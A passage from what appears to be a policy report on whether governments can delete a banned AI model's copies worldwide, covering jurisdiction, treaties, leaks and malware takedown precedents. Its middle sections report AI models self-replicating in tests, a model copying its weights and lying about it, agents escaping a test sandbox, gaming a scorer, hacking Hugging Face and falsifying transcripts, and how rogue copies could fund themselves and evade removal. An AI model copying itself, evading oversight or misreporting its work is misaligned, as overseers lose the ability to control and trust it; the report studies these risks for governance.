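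Courts may also decline to claim worldwide reach. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for removing links about individuals from only some versions of its search engine. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links from every version. It accepted that worldwide removal would protect people's data most fully and that the EU could legislate for it. But many countries do not recognize a right to have such links removed, and others strike a different balance between privacy and access to information. EU legislators had not indicated that the right should apply outside the Union, and had set up no procedure for working with foreign authorities on such removals.

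The CJEU did not forbid worldwide removal, and national authorities in the EU may still order it in suitable cases. But a statute that does not specify its territorial reach is a weak basis for a worldwide deletion order. The AI Act's power to withdraw or recall a model has this weakness, because it refers to the market, which a court could well read as only the European market. Legislators who want an order to cover a company's copies everywhere would do better to write this into the law.

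### Private holders with no ties to the ordering state

A company with no office, bank account or customers in a country can often ignore that country's orders. European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that collected photos of people's faces from the internet and built a search tool for police and other customers. In October 2022 the French regulator fined Clearview €20 million and gave it two months to delete the data of people in France and prove it had done so. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, Clearview sent no proof, and in April 2023 the regulator added a penalty of €5.2 million.

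Two years later, the investigative outlet Solomon (2025) reported that Clearview had not paid its European fines and apparently had not deleted the data either. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company did not contest most of the decisions. Doing so would have cost money, and it had little to lose by not responding. A regulator can ask an American court for help, but courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines or enforce its penal laws, even when they would enforce an ordinary debt.

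Clearview's case closely resembles the deletion of a model. The regulators knew who held the data and where the company was, had clear authority under their own law, and were dealing with a company in a friendly country, the United States. The order still appears to have failed. An anonymous person with a copy of a banned model, in a country on bad terms with the one that banned it, would be much harder to deal with.

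A frustrated government's next step is to threaten people instead of companies. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports noyb's view that executives could face personal liability, including jail. A conviction would erase nothing in the United States, but it could make travel to Europe risky for the executives. This might work on executives who do business around the world, but not on someone who has never planned to visit Austria.

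The remaining option is for the holder's own government to extradite the person or seize the copy. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. If keeping the model is legal where the holder lives, that government usually has no basis for doing either.

### Foreign governments

When a foreign government has the copy, an order from another country's court or regulator is of very little use. Under state immunity, national courts generally cannot give orders to other states. There are exceptions for commercial activity, and one might apply to a government that sold access to a model. But courts are far more reluctant to allow seizure of property that a state uses for official purposes, which would almost certainly include a model in a defense ministry.

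International bodies can do little more to enforce a deletion order. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, can each veto a resolution. In practice, the government that wants the copy deleted has to persuade the government that holds it, or use pressure such as sanctions or cyber operations.

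A private contractor does not automatically share its government customer's immunity. Clearview argued in Britain that its work for foreign police and government agencies took it outside British data protection law. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), but gave Clearview permission to appeal in December. If the ruling stands, Britain can regulate such a company but would still need a way to make it obey. A foreign ministry could also avoid British regulation by moving the copy onto its own servers.

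### Asking the other country for help

When a holder is out of reach, the usual remedy is mutual legal assistance, which means asking the government that has power over the holder for help. A prosecutor drafts a request, and the justice ministry sends it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law, and a local prosecutor may need a court order before the local police carry it out. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), WLF, an American legal foundation, argued that the investigators should have used mutual legal assistance to ask the Irish government for the emails.

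The procedure respects the host country's authority but is slow. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention on cybercrime found that requests for stored data typically took six to 24 months. In six months, someone with a one-gigabit connection could send a model the size of Kimi K3 over 1,200 times.

Mutual legal assistance is also a tool of criminal law, so a regulator's civil order, such as one from the FTC, would normally not qualify. A government would have to open a criminal investigation first.

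The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, is the main agreement on electronic evidence. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China or Russia. One member can ask another to preserve data quickly, for at least 60 days, to allow time for a full request. Members keep contact points open around the clock for urgent requests. A member can also ask another to search a computer on its territory, seize or secure the data and hand it over. Investigators may get data directly from a computer in another member country only if the data is public or someone with lawful authority over it consents.

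One provision, which comes close to deletion, requires every member to give its authorities the power to "render inaccessible or remove" data when they search a computer. The convention's definition of computer data includes programs and probably covers model weights. However, the official explanatory report describes removal as temporary. The authorities take the data away from the suspect without destroying it, and can return it when the case is over. The report gives computer viruses and bomb-making instructions as examples of data that might need this treatment. So a cooperative country could take a dangerous model off a server during a criminal case, but it would then hold a copy itself.

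The UN Convention against Cybercrime could bring in some countries that the Budapest Convention lacks. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and China and Russia were among the states that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Its members would help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A country could meet that threshold by making possession of a banned model punishable by four years. But the country that receives a request may refuse it if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or to protect its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

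How the holder got the model therefore matters a great deal. If a hacker stole the weights, both treaties treat the break-in as a crime, so the host country has grounds to search for the stolen copy and seize it. The UN convention also lets countries request the confiscation of equipment used in such crimes. If the holder downloaded the weights legally from a public website, and the host country has not banned the model, neither treaty obliges that country to destroy the copy or take any other action against it.

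Cross-border requests can be much faster when countries trust each other's courts. Since August 2026, an authority in one EU country has been able to demand electronic evidence directly from a service provider in another, which normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The CLOUD Act allows the United States to make similar agreements with other governments, and it has made them with Britain and Australia. All of these arrangements are for obtaining or preserving data.

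The EU has one fast cross-border power to remove material, a regulation on terrorist content that has applied since June 2022. It lets an authority in any member country order a hosting service in another to take such content down within one hour. This works because the members have agreed on what counts as terrorist content, which no comparable group of countries has done for dangerous models. Even then, the hosting service must keep what it removed for six months in case of a legal challenge or criminal investigation.

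### Ships, satellites and embassies

Ships on the high seas are still subject to national law, although people sometimes look there for an escape from it because the high seas belong to no country. Under the Lotus judgment, a ship there is under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, much as if it were part of that country's territory. A data center on a ship registered in Liberia is therefore subject to Liberian law. Liberia can order the owner to delete a model, or it can let another country's navy board the ship.

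Liberia might well agree to let the United States board a Liberian ship that holds a copy of the AI system. It has already promised a quick answer when American forces want to board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, and they may go ahead if they hear nothing within two hours. That agreement does not cover AI models, but it shows that a ship can be easier to reach than a building on land. Flying no flag would not protect the owner either, because any country's warship may stop and board a stateless vessel. The flag of a country that refuses all boarding requests would protect the owner better, but renting a server in that country would give much the same protection.

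Fixed platforms at sea offer little protection from a deletion order. Within 200 nautical miles of land, the coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial islands and most other installations. Farther out the law is less settled, but a platform still needs fuel, supplies and a network connection, and its owners and crew are still subject to the laws of their own countries. The best-known attempt at a data haven was HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime fort about seven miles off the English coast whose occupants call it an independent country. The fort was inside British territorial waters by then, because Britain had extended them from three to 12 miles in 1987. HavenCo relied on the mainland for its internet connection and had few customers, and it closed within a decade.

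AI models can now also run in orbit. In November 2025, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, and ran an open-weight model from Google on it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, even though no country may claim territory in space. Countries must also authorize and continually supervise what their companies do there. The US government can therefore order an American company that operates an American-registered satellite to send the command that erases the weights, just as it could for a server in Dublin.

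The law is less clear when a company in one country buys a satellite registered in another, or when nobody registers it. In the first case, one government may have formal jurisdiction while the people who can send commands live under a different one. Officials also can't easily reach a satellite to search it. If the operator refuses to cooperate, a government can target the ground stations that the satellite needs to communicate, which would cut off the model without erasing it. A satellite in a low enough orbit will eventually fall and burn up, but this may take many years.

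Immunity creates a more serious gap than either the sea or space, because it can stop a willing government from acting on its own soil. Estonia keeps backups of important state data in a "data embassy," a data center in Luxembourg, in case of an invasion or a major cyberattack. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and the data and equipment are immune from search and seizure. If the data embassy held a banned model, Luxembourg could not lawfully go in and erase it, although Estonia could.

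Luxembourg chose to grant that immunity, and a government worried about AI could exclude models from any similar agreement. Ordinary embassies are harder to deal with. Nearly every country has accepted the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, under which the host country may not enter an embassy without consent, search its archives or open a diplomatic bag. The convention limits the bag to diplomatic documents and articles for official use, but the host cannot lawfully check. A portable drive holding a leading model would easily fit in a diplomatic bag. A government that wanted to keep a banned model could therefore store a copy in its embassy in the country that banned it, and the police there could not lawfully go in to look for it.

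## How do copies get abroad, and can they keep running there?

Most of the copies now abroad got there legally. Developers put them on foreign servers, licensed them to foreign companies or published them for anyone to download. People have also leaked a few models. Models have also copied themselves to new computers, but all the known cases happened in tests. Once abroad, a copy can stay on a drive for years at almost no cost. Running it takes chips, electricity, money and usually a person who wants it to run.

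### Foreign deployment and licensing

Developers put models in other countries to answer local customers faster, to satisfy laws that require data to stay in the country, or because the chips are there. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from data centers in Europe and Asia, and Amazon does the same with Anthropic's. Customers send questions but never receive the weights, so an order to the company can still cover these copies.

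Some customers want to run a model in their own data center. Since 2025, Google has offered them its Gemini models on machines that can work without an internet connection. Early customers included Singapore government agencies. The hardware is supposed to keep the customer from extracting the weights. But a machine with no connection can't receive a deletion command, so someone would have to erase the model on site, with the customer's permission.

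### Open release

Publishing a model spreads copies faster than any other route, and nobody can reverse it. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, it acknowledged in the model card that attackers could retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that open models are widely seen as three to six months behind the best closed ones. An ability that exists only on one company's servers today may therefore be on private drives in dozens of countries next year. A government could ban future releases, but it would face strong opposition. In July 2026, many of the largest technology companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI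 and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

### Leaks and theft

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Mistral, a French developer, had licensed a compressed copy of one of its models to an early customer it trusted. In January 2024 an employee of that customer put the copy online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

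There is less evidence of theft from the leading closed developers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure while working with Chinese companies. The files described chips and software and did not include model weights. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a thief took the weights of one of its leading closed models. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an intelligence service would keep quiet about stealing a model, and the developer might not know.

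### Tests of self-replication

A model replicates itself if it copies its weights and the software around them to another computer and starts the copy there. Researchers first tested parts of this task. In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, direct access to a second machine, and it produced a working copy in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, from the same year, splits the task into getting resources, getting the weights out, setting up the copy and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the benchmark did not require it to do them all in sequence. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models' success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

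In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the American organization Palisade Research tested the steps together. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a full set of weights and software to it, and start the new copy. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B. The results show how well Claude and GPT can do the task, but their own weights were never at risk.

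| Model | Attempts without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
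| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests and Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124. If refusals count as failures, the models' success rates fall to 15% and 7%. But the models refused inconsistently, and retraining can remove refusals from an open model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the 81% is probably a low estimate of what the best models can now do on this task.

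The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The sequence took two hours and 41 minutes, whereas a request for mutual legal assistance typically takes at least six months.

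Longer chains are much less reliable than that run suggests. In a more controlled version of the test, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those rates hold, the chance of completing all three steps without a retry is about one in a thousand. A real copy could keep trying, but each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice it.

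The experiment left out most of what would make copying hard in the real world. The researchers built the target servers themselves, gave each a single simple flaw and no defenses, stored login details where real applications seldom keep them, and told the model which server to attack. Every target also had suitable AI chips and enough disk space, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Nobody was trying to detect or remove the copies, and the copies did not have to pay for anything.

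The test also measured ability rather than inclination, since the models were following instructions. Other experiments have looked at inclination. In one by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, researchers strongly instructed Claude 3 Opus to pursue a goal, and it copied what it believed were its own weights to another server and then lied about it (Fortune, 2026). In another study, the same model tried to take its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents suggesting that its developer would make it comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the measured ability rose.

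### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The test environment had no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026), but the agents found a way out. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, mainly by learning how its automatic scorer worked.

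OpenAI has not reported that any weights left the company. Its August technical report describes stolen credentials, private code and copied test data. Fortune points out that the company could still identify the model responsible and control its access. It could not do that with a model that had copied itself to someone else's machine.

An essay on the incident, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy is running elsewhere, although its author thought an escape was not very likely. The independent investigators did not examine this. They concentrated on the days up to July 13, and their remit excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, when a theft of weights would be most plausible. In that compromise, agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research computing on July 19. Wijk and colleagues also found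 small falsifications in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated, so the agents' own records are not ideal evidence. Network records would be better, because the weights of a leading model would make an unusually large transfer. For comparison, one of the files the agents took was 731 MB.

OpenAI's cleanup shows how easily a company can overlook a copy of its own model. By July 23, it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked down the weights. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, which few people or programs were using, and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI missed this checkpoint in its first sweep even though it controlled the machines, had strong reason to be thorough and had outside experts helping.

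OpenAI encrypted the research model's checkpoints, moved them to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, but it did not destroy the model. In September, the model's activity was still the most severe of its kind that OpenAI had identified from its models, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

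### Stored copies and running copies

A dormant copy can't earn money, spread or answer questions until a person or another program loads it onto suitable chips. A running copy uses electricity and network traffic, and somebody gets the bill. The host can switch it off, but this normally leaves a dormant copy on the machine's disk.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, mainly because training involves much more arithmetic. For each token (a fragment of a word), running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight, while training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every weight. Training a model on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating 60 trillion tokens with the finished model, which would take a single copy producing 100 tokens a second about 19,000 years. To finish training within months,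 a developer needs thousands of chips working in parallel. Someone who only wants to run the model needs only enough chips to hold the weights.

The number of chips needed varies a lot between models. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, an older AI chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Qwen3.5-122B needed two of the newer H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB and each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it would need at least 20 of them just to hold its weights. At the same prices, that would cost $50 to $80 an hour, or roughly $440,000 to $700,000 a year. A medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could afford that, but few individuals could.

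Electricity is not much of an obstacle. Twenty H100s would fit in three standard servers, which draw up to about 10 kilowatts each. Together the servers would use about as much power as 25 American homes, which would not stand out in an office building or a small factory. Running the smaller Qwen model takes no more power than running a gaming computer.

Someone also has to host the machine. A cloud company normally requires a payment card and may ask for identification. Buying the chips avoids the cloud company, but the buyer has to find a seller, and US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to some countries.

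A banned model can most easily keep running abroad if somebody there wants to run it, such as a business that relies on it, a criminal group or an intelligence service. The operator can pay the bills and replace a broken drive, so the model doesn't need to be able to copy itself or earn money. In a non-cooperating state, the model can run for as long as the operator has a use for it.

### Agents that could pay their own way

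A harder case would be an agent that needed no operator at all. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how today's agents might develop into self-sustaining ones. They distinguish four levels:

1. The agent uses tools and works on long tasks, but a human supplies its accounts, computing and money. Ending the process or canceling its credentials stops it.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, and shutting that down can stop it however much money it has.
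3. The agent can rent new machines, move its memory and keys to them, and start further copies. The loss of any one machine no longer matters much.
4. The agent can also change its own strategies, tools and code when platforms block it or a source of income dries up.

The Hugging Face attackers were at the first level, since OpenAI supplied all their computing. They should have been easy to stop, and they were once OpenAI understood what was happening, which took until July 20.

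An agent reaches the second level at the break-even point, where its expected revenue E[R] over some period is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are what the agent spends on inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts that it has to repeat, since an agent that succeeds at one job in five still pays for all five.

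By this standard, the evidence that Qu and colleagues collected in April 2026 was fairly weak. One agent had reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, the lowest running cost they mention, a week of continuous operation costs $168, which would have left $32 for everything else. Running on two H100s would have cost at least $840 for the same week. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects such as animation and architectural design, one of the best agents completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. The paper also lists reliability over long tasks as a central obstacle, because small early errors build up.

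Later results have made much of this out of date. The 2.5% figure is from October 2025. According to METR, an American research organization that tests AI models, the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would have grown about elevenfold by December 2026. The Hugging Face incident also makes it hard to argue that agents can't sustain a long project, because hundreds of them worked together for days, assigning one another work and building on each other's discoveries.

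It is less clear that an agent could make a steady profit. Qu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive test that measured both revenue and costs. Even a more capable agent might not profit, because other people would be running equally capable agents and competing for the same work, which would push prices down toward the cost of computing. A fugitive agent would have to pay for hiding as well as computing. Fraud and theft do not face the same price competition, and the paper warns that an agent seeking steady income might drift toward crime because it pays better.

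Developers' greed might make self-funding agents easier to stop, at least at first. A developer could let each copy keep its earnings, put all the money in a shared wallet, or take a share of each copy's surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the last two arrangements, which pay the developer, to appear first. Both would leave a trail of payments to a person investigators might be able to arrest, and a developer who controls a shared wallet could cut off the copies' money.

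### When copies start faster than authorities remove them

Qu and colleagues argue that, at the third level, a population of agents persists if new copies start faster than authorities and hosts remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Applying this condition to worldwide average rates can give the wrong answer.

In an invented example, 1,000 copies are running, and their number would grow 10% a day if none were removed. Cooperating states hold 900 of the copies and remove 15% of them a day. Non-cooperating states hold the other 100 and remove only 2% a day. The average removal rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 2% = 13.7%, which is above 10%, so removal appears to be outpacing growth.

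The number of copies falls by 5% a day in the cooperating states but grows by 8% a day elsewhere, doubling there about every nine days.

| Day | Copies in cooperating states | Copies elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 439 | 294 | 733 |
| 27 | 225 | 799 | 1,024 |
| 60 | 41 | 10,126 | 10,167 |

The total number of copies falls for two weeks, and officials might reasonably report progress, but by day 27 it is back above 1,000. No government has relaxed its efforts, but the average removal rate has dropped below 5% by then because most of the remaining copies are in places where few get removed. Even if the cooperating states had erased all 900 of their copies on the first day, the other 100 would have grown to more than 10,000 by day 60.

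The example assumes that copies start at the same rate everywhere, stay in the group of countries where they began, and never run out of chips to rent. Real growth at 8% a day could not last long, because suitable chips are scarce and somebody has to pay for them. But copies that could move would go where removal was slowest, which would make the problem worse. The campaign succeeds only if removal outpaces new starts everywhere copies can find hosting. Governments could achieve this by removing copies faster or by making it harder for new ones to start.

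When there are very few copies, they may all disappear by chance. If each copy independently starts others and disappears at constant average rates, the chance that a single copy's descendants all die out is the removal rate divided by the start rate. In the non-cooperating states of the example, this is 2/10, or 20%. With ten copies, the chance is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, so an early response is much more likely to succeed than a late one. The calculation covers only running copies, and even after these have all disappeared, the system can be restarted from a copy stored on a forgotten drive.

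### How large could such a population become?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an influential early analysis that METR published in November 2024, considered how AI agents might get hold of a model's weights, earn money (for example through email fraud), buy computing power and hide from the authorities. No model could carry out all these steps at the time, but the paper found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. Its authors disagreed about how important the threat was.

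Developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies, even as models' measured ability to do it has risen. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

The main reply to METR's analysis is that a large operation is easier to detect, and that governments can stop it from paying for computing. If each copy needed two H100s, 10,000 copies would need 20,000 of them and cost $50,000 to $80,000 an hour. Few customers buy on that scale, and the sellers know who they are. But a hundred copies would need only 200 chips, and whoever rented them could easily pass for a startup. Air and colleagues add that large model transfers and new inference servers are routine in the AI industry,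 so the signs of a spreading model look much like ordinary business.

Blocking payments would work best at the large cloud companies, which already know most of their customers. Qu and colleagues reply that agents could spread across providers and countries and pay in cryptocurrency. They argue that central control affects how common such agents are but can't prevent them from existing. This seems right, and it matters more for deletion than for METR's original question, which was whether rogue agents could become numerous enough to do enormous damage. Good monitoring of large chip purchases might well prevent that. But permanent deletion requires eliminating every copy, and a few dozen small ones might survive the same monitoring for years.

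### Agents on blockchain-based computing

Some developers have tried to make agents independent of banks and cloud companies by using blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together. An agent can hold a cryptocurrency wallet, which no bank can close. The wallet works for whoever has its secret key and requires no proof of identity. Truth Terminal, an early example, is a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet. On Spore.fun, agents compete with one another and produce new agents. Qu and colleagues consider these systems fragile because most have a single source of income, usually the sale of a novelty cryptocurrency.

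When an AI agent uses a blockchain, its model hardly ever runs there. The model runs on ordinary AI chips, while the blockchain handles payments and records. The computers that maintain a blockchain typically all repeat the same calculations to check one another, which would be far too expensive for a model with billions of weights. Some networks let agents rent AI chips from strangers, and may also use protected hardware that keeps the machine's owner from reading the agent's memory or taking its keys. This makes it harder for the owner to find out that the machine is running a banned model.

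Whoever owns the chips a copy runs on can still unplug them. The chips also need a building and an internet provider, and both are under some country's law. Many agents pay a company for access to a model instead of having their own weights, so that company can cut them off. An agent may also lose access to its money. Many people prefer to be paid in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, and the companies behind the largest ones can freeze the coins at a particular address. An agent that avoided stablecoins would still need to find hosts that accepted other cryptocurrencies, and most of those hosts would eventually want ordinary money to pay for their electricity.

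## What happened when states tried to eliminate other things that can be copied or hidden?

No government is known to have tried to erase an AI model worldwide. But governments have tried to eliminate malicious software, banned programs, the smallpox virus and chemical weapons, sometimes with help from nearly every other country. They often greatly reduced the use of these things, but could seldom be sure that none were left.

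### Emotet and Conficker

Emotet was a malicious program that spread through email attachments. Its operators controlled the infected computers as a network, or botnet, and sold access to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware or steal bank details. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over the several hundred servers that ran the botnet, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

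The police then used Emotet's update system to disable it. Infected computers regularly downloaded new versions from the servers, so the police replaced the malware there with their own file, which cut each computer off from the operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million. On April 25 the police uninstalled Emotet from all the computers they could reach.

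Emotet was back by mid-November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new versions of Emotet on computers it already controlled. The police had erased the copies on victims' computers, but somebody still had the program and could build new servers. Emotet also had customers who wanted it back. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought that the criminals behind the Conti ransomware played a large part in its return. Europol was still looking for Emotet's alleged organizer in June 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Europol's Hunt Begins for Emotet Malware Mastermind* (2024).

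The Qakbot malware had infected more than 700,000 computers. The FBI and its foreign partners seized 52 of its servers in August 2023, but the malware returned, and its alleged leader remained free in Russia, according to TechRadar's *Malware affiliate pyramid scheme is shuttered by US feds*.

A change to Microsoft Office probably did more lasting damage to the Emotet malware than the police did, although it erased no copies. Emotet had relied on macros, small programs inside Word and Excel documents. In July 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet, and Emotet infections dropped sharply. According to WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023), the operators tried other methods in March 2023 and then went quiet, probably because they had not found one that worked as well.

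Copies of an AI model would be harder to find and delete than copies of Emotet. Emotet's copies kept contacting a server for instructions, which gave the police a list of infected machines and a way to send each one a deletion command. A file of weights on a drive doesn't contact a server. The owners of the infected computers also didn't want Emotet, whereas most people who have a copy of a model got it on purpose.

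Even copies that nobody wants can last a long time. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers without anyone opening a file), appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Many people had not installed the patch. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. The worm's author could send the machines new instructions by registering just one of these addresses. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out how the worm generated the addresses and blocked or registered them before the author could.

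The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The group had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to cooperate, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). It largely succeeded, and the author lost control of most of the infected machines. Such blocking works only while somebody keeps it up. A security company had earlier tried the same method against a botnet called Srizbi, but it could afford to continue for only about two weeks, and the operators regained control.

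The group had much less success in removing the worm itself. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but the centers had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. Infections declined more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines.

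The Conficker worm was still spreading in July 2026, mainly in old industrial networks (Carhart and Hoff, 2026, *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*). A refinery may depend on a 20-year-old control computer that cannot run modern antivirus software, and the maker's contract may forbid changes to the computer. Even after a successful cleanup, a contractor's USB drive can bring the worm back.

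Mozi, a botnet of devices such as home routers, has also outlasted its operators. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its authors or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to shut it down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, later counted about 12,500 infected devices a day, not far below the 17,000 another team found in 2022. Mozi has no central server to seize, since every infected device can pass the program on to others.

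Both programs survive by constantly infecting new machines, which a stored model does not do. They can run on almost any neglected computer, while a large AI model needs expensive chips whose owner would probably notice the cost of running them. A running copy of a banned model is therefore less likely than Conficker to survive through neglect, although a stored copy could easily survive that way.

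### DeCSS and The Pirate Bay

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption from DVDs. American film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting the program, and in 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the magazine to stop. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen after the industry complained, but two courts acquitted him in 2003.

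By then people had printed the code on T-shirts, turned it into a haiku and encoded it as a prime number. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an injunction in a separate case, partly because so many people had the code that it was probably no longer a trade secret. Free video players still use software that does the same job.

The essential part of DeCSS takes up a few hundred characters, so thousands of people could republish it as a joke or a protest. The weights of a leading AI model are far too large to print on a T-shirt, but people who object to a ban on the model could still share them as a torrent, as somebody did with LLaMA. Many of those people would learn that the model existed from a court order naming it.

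The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website that helps people find torrents of films and music, has survived two police raids. Swedish police seized its servers in May 2006, and the site was back within three days, running for a time from the Netherlands. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four people connected with it. Police raided it again in December 2014, and it returned about seven weeks later. The site stores only the information needed to find the films and music, not the files themselves. In 2012 a copy of its whole index took up about 90 MB, so the operators, or anyone else, could easily keep a backup.

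Courts in Britain and elsewhere ordered internet providers to block the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, and economists Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied how users responded. When British providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, people mostly moved to other pirate sites. When providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90% and total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%. Determined users could still find the films. Blocking a single download site for a banned AI model would probably have as little effect as the 2012 block, but blocking most of the popular ones might discourage casual users.

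### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit the same fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw the money to a new address. An observer can see every deposit and every withdrawal but can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. The programs run on the thousands of computers that maintain the blockchain, and no company or person can switch them off.

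On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The project's website went down. Two days later Dutch investigators arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in 2024. A US jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, on one count in August 2025 but could not agree on two others, which prosecutors asked to retry, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* (2026).

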